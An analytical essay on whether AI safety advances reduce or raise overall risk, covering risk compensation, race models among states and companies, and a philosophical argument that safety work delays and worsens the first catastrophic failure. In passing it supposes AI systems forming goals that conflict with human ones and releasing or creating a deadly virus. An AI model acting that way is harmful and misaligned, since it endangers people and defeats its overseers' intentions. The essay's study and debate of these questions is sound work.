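A small model shows what the size depends on. A builder picks a speed x, which can stand for how powerful a system it deploys, how widely or how soon. The chance of an accident is p = x²/s, where s is the builder's safety knowledge, and an accident costs the builder L. If each unit of speed brings a benefit of b, the builder picks the x that maximises

b·x − L·x²/s.

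Going slightly faster brings in b per unit of speed and adds 2L·x/s to the expected loss. The builder stops where these are equal, at x = bs/(2L), and the chance of an accident is then

p = b²s/(4L²).

More safety knowledge therefore means more accidents. If b is 2 and L is 10, doubling s from 1 to 2 raises the speed from 0.1 to 0.2 and the chance of an accident from 1% to 2%. Doubling s halves the danger at any given speed, but the builder also goes twice as fast, which quadruples the danger because it grows with the square of the speed. The builder's expected profit rises from 0.1 to 0.2, while neighbours who would lose 100 in an accident face an expected loss of 2 instead of 1.

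This builder values every extra unit of speed as much as the last. If instead each doubling of speed is worth the same amount, the benefit is b·ln x and the chance of an accident is b/(2L) regardless of s, because the builder speeds up just enough to cancel the safety improvement. If the benefit approaches a ceiling, the builder speeds up by less and the risk falls. If the builder cannot change speed, the risk falls in proportion to s. In the table, all four builders start from the same point, with L at 10.

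| How the builder values speed | Speed at s = 1 | Speed at s = 2 | Accident risk at s = 1 | Accident risk at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every extra unit is worth the same (benefit 2x) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1% | 2% |
| Every doubling is worth the same (benefit 0.2 ln x) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1% | 1% |
| The benefit approaches a ceiling (ceiling minus 0.02/x) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1% | 0.8% |
| The builder cannot change speed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1% | 0.5% |

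The same technology can move down the table as it matures. If aircraft still crashed as often as the earliest ones, hardly anyone would fly, so fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Early safety improvements made the airline industry possible, which led to more crashes. Airlines today would gain little from flying more recklessly, so further improvements mostly save lives.

A limit on speed has a similar effect. If the first builder in the table cannot go faster than 0.15, the risk climbs from 1% to 1.5% as s rises from 1 to 1.5. The builder is then at the limit, so further increases in s lower the risk. It falls to 0.75% at s = 3, which means that a large safety advance reduces the risk here even though a small one raises it.

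The builder's loss matters even more than safety knowledge, because the formula squares it. If a government doubled the first builder's liability when a new tool doubled s, the risk would fall from 1% to 0.5% instead of rising to 2%. False confidence raises the risk. A builder who wrongly believes that s has doubled will choose a speed of 0.2 and expect a 2% chance of an accident, but face a 4% chance.

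### States that race

Having a rival makes speed more valuable and sometimes leads a builder to act before it is ready. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that compete to be first to use a technology whose failure would harm both. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and has some chance of rising a level in each period. It can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it reaches the middle level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, at a higher risk of disaster. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

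The winner scores 0 and the loser scores −e, where e is *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state minds its rival winning. If there is a disaster, both states score −1, so even bitter enemies in this model would rather lose than suffer one.

A simplified version with a single move shows why a state that is behind might still gamble. If it waits, it loses and scores −e. If it deploys at once, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses anyway. Deploying is the better choice when

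e × (w + d) > d.

Suppose w is 0.4 and d is 0.11. The state gambles if its enmity is above about 0.22. A safety advance that halves d lowers this threshold to about 0.12. A state with an enmity of 0.15 would have waited before the advance and now accepts a 5.5% chance of disaster, so its deployment is a marginal project. A state with an enmity of 0.8 would have gambled in either case, so the advance halves the danger from its deployment.

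The full model gives the same pattern. In one numerical example, with enmity at 0.3, both states can hold back when the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, deploying only the weaker version if they draw level. When the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. An improvement from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the total risk. Stafford and colleagues found that making the most powerful version safer is sure to help only once both states are using it at every stage of the race. Hostile states reach that point sooner, so safety advances are more likely to help between enemies than between mild competitors.

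Helping a rival catch up could make a race safer or more dangerous. A hostile state that is behind, but whose cruder technology has a fair chance of success, will cut corners. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and it becomes more careful. A less hostile state, or one too far behind to have a real chance, waits and starts to take risks only as it catches up. The paper recommends reducing enmity as a more dependable policy, because in the model less enmity never raises the risk.

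The paper also suggests that researchers should sometimes keep a small safety advance to themselves until they have a large one, or work on the safety of a weaker version of the technology that states might use instead. In its example, partial improvements might persuade governments to deploy fully autonomous weapons while substantial dangers remained. This advice applies less to the Pentagon, which has already decided to accept the risks of imperfect alignment.

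### What rivals know about each other

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to develop a technology. Each has a random research capability and chooses how much performance to give up for safety. Better performance improves a state's odds of winning. The winner uses the technology and avoids a disaster with a probability equal to its chosen safety level. A race is *decisive* if a small lead in performance greatly changes the odds of winning, and decisive races are usually more dangerous.

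The effect is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins and each state knows how capable the other is. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. That chance rises to 90% with a lead of 0.09 and falls to zero with a lead of 0.9 or more.

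Openness can therefore lower the risk states take if it shows them that they are far apart, but raise it if they turn out to be close. Compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability, openness reduces the risk when the race is not very decisive and can raise it when the race is highly decisive. States that do not know even their own capability take no more risk than states that do, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

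The paper's example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 long-range missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The case shows that a mistaken fear of falling behind can speed up a race, but it doesn't show that such fear leads builders to skip safety checks.

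This model leaves out safety knowledge. It assumes that each unit of safety requires giving up a unit of performance, so it can't be used to predict what happens when researchers find a way to be safe that sacrifices less performance. The model is more relevant to the testing and forecasting of AI capabilities, from which companies learn how they compare with their rivals. Even a perfectly accurate test could make two companies hurry if it showed that they were almost level.

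### Companies that race

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, imagine that researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. They ask how the systems that companies deploy several years later could be just as risky as before.

In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation describes a curve showing the most performance a company can get at each level of safety. A discovery that raises the curve would let a company keep its old performance and be safer, but competition pushes it to trade some of the added safety for more performance. Together, rivals may use up the whole improvement this way.

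Companies cannot do this if they have already reached a *performance boundary*, where extra performance costs more than it is worth. The boundary works like the speed limit of 0.15 in the small model. As a result, safety research helps most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. If companies are holding back out of caution, a small advance in safety may encourage them to stop holding back, and only a large one is sure to help.

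This model can also produce a net rise in risk, but only under the restrictive assumptions that the improvement works at every level of performance and that a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers a net rise highly unlikely in practice, so its view of the trade-off is much less alarming than the results of Stafford and colleagues.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the compensation with a model of three companies that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on building stronger AI models. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. In the baseline case, each company spends 50% of its computing power on this research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering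 to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of a catastrophe during that time is 75%.

In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their research share the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise the share to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. For this and larger improvements, the companies' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Even companies under a common rule that maximises their joint profit would speed up slightly, though their risk would still fall, from 5.8% to 4.9%.

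Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the research share of 50%, so these percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more useful than its size, but even the direction applies only to companies already in the race. The model does not cover whether safer technology would bring in new companies.

It does suggest that safety work achieves far more when something else limits speed. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common rule on the pace of research, the same spending would bring it to about 4%. A single company that slowed to that pace alone would achieve only 27% of the rule's reduction, because its rivals would slow down much less. On these assumptions, Anthropic's decision to delay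 its next model would reduce the danger, but by much less than an agreed delay.

| Model | What the competitors choose | Effect of better safety knowledge on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | When to deploy, and which version | Can raise it, unless they already deploy the most powerful version they have |
| Trager and colleagues | A balance of safety and performance | Usually lowers it, though competition can use up the whole gain |
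| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How much performance to give up for safety | No prediction |
| Gan | How much computing power to spend on research | Lowers it, with about a quarter to a third of the gain lost |

The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how much the competitors are holding back. In the first model, a state that is waiting can switch suddenly to a dangerous version after a small improvement in safety. In Gan's model, companies are already racing hard and adjust their speed gradually. To choose between the models, we would need to know how differently companies and governments would act if they did not fear accidents. Nobody has tested the models against a record of AI accidents.

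### The climber who is bound to fall

The argument about the rock climber and her chalk needs no rivals. Cappelen and colleagues build it from four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it.
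4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers offer this argument partly as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but hardly anyone believes the conclusion. They ask defenders of safety work to say which premise they reject, and they leave open whether the argument also applies to nuclear weapons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI gains one unit of power a year and that the harm from a failure is the square of its power. A safety measure delays the first failure from year 2, when it would do 4 units of harm, to year 5, when it would do 25. If failure is still certain, the measure is a mistake. But if the measure might prevent failure altogether, the expected harm is 25 times the remaining chance of failure, which is less than 4 if that chance is below 16%.

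### Optimism

The reply that Cappelen and colleagues call Optimism rejects the first premise. They point out that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, because making disasters rarer also gives AI more time to become powerful before the next one.

They give three reasons to doubt that it can. The first is that every safety measure has bottlenecks, because it depends on fallible people and devices, such as the programmers who write it or the switch that cuts the power. The second is that getting closer to perfect safety takes ever more precision, while doing damage takes none. The third concerns using AI itself to improve safety. Even if AI's power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, random fluctuations would sometimes make the power to harm greater, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

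Whether failure is certain depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after a century and over 99% after five centuries. But if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that no failure ever happens is about 81%. Bottlenecks matter because they could stop the yearly risk from falling below some minimum. If that minimum is low, failure becomes almost certain only over centuries, and people would have the benefits of the technology in the meantime, so the argument is more persuasive if the minimum is high.

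The first premise of the climbing argument is much weaker if developers can align very powerful AI with human values. Two of the same philosophers and a colleague raised doubts about this in another paper, and a critic defended the possibility. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne returned to several of their original doubts, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

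### Mitigation

Another reply is to assume that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures, such as a medicine against a virus that an AI system is about to release. They doubt that such measures could contain a final catastrophe, because the same fallible people would run them, and because undoing harm is harder than causing it and, in the case of death, impossible.

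They also argue that mitigation can make matters worse by spreading out the times at which failures happen. In their example, a failure does 4 units of harm in year 2, 25 in year 5 and 64 in year 8. If a failure is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8, the average date is still year 5, but the expected harm rises from 25 to (4 + 64) ÷ 2 = 34. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the reduction in harm that mitigation is meant to achieve. A measure that halved the harm from every failure would bring the 34 down to 17, which is less than the original 25. There is also no general reason to expect mitigation to spread out the dates of failures.

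They concede that some measures both prevent failures and make them less harmful. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climb easier and give a falling climber something to grab, so a higher climb with handles might be safer than a lower one without. The Pentagon's limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may attack work somewhat like this.

### Looking beyond the first failure

Cappelen and colleagues group the remaining replies as Holism, the view that a safety measure shouldn't be judged by the first failure alone. People may learn more from a bad failure than from a mild one. The benefits of AI may outweigh even a catastrophe. Or the catastrophe may happen regardless, in which case people might as well prevent the smaller disasters before it.

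Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this last possibility with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first attack hits the town and is far worse, but 2,000 fewer people die. They accept this but deny that AI is so simple, because an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one, just as the loss of the village might alert the town.

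They answer the point about learning by saying that a safety measure that makes one climb worse makes every climb worse. This only partly answers the objection, because a climber who falls starts again from the ground, while AI developers who repair a fault after a small disaster can carry on from where they were. In the numerical example, suppose the developers suffer the failure in year 2, repair the fault, and still have the larger failure in year 5. The total harm is 4 + 25 = 29, compared with 25 if the safety measure had prevented the early failure. Leaving the measure out helps only if the early failure makes people stop, slow down or become much more careful. Sverdlovsk is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet programme moved to another city and continued.

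As for the benefits, Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus, so nobody can be confident that the good would outweigh the harm. This is a reason to be unsure whether the net effect would be good or bad, but it does not show that safety measures make it worse.

They also suggest that if AI seems safe, investors will put more money into it, development will go faster, and the catastrophe will come sooner. This is another form of the enabling claim. It requires only that fear of accidents was holding investors back and that the extra money speeds up dangerous work more than it speeds up protection.

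### Pausing

After skimming the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, a reader who posted its abstract on the web forum LessWrong objected that the paper overlooks pausing or halting AI development, the main safety measure that some campaigners want. Stopping does not help the climber get higher, so the third premise does not apply to it. If she can be persuaded to come down, the first premise fails as well.

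The objection narrows the argument without refuting it. Interpretability, testing and better training may all still raise total risk if developers use them to justify building more powerful systems. But in that case the argument doesn't support doing less safety work while leaving development unrestricted. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from it.
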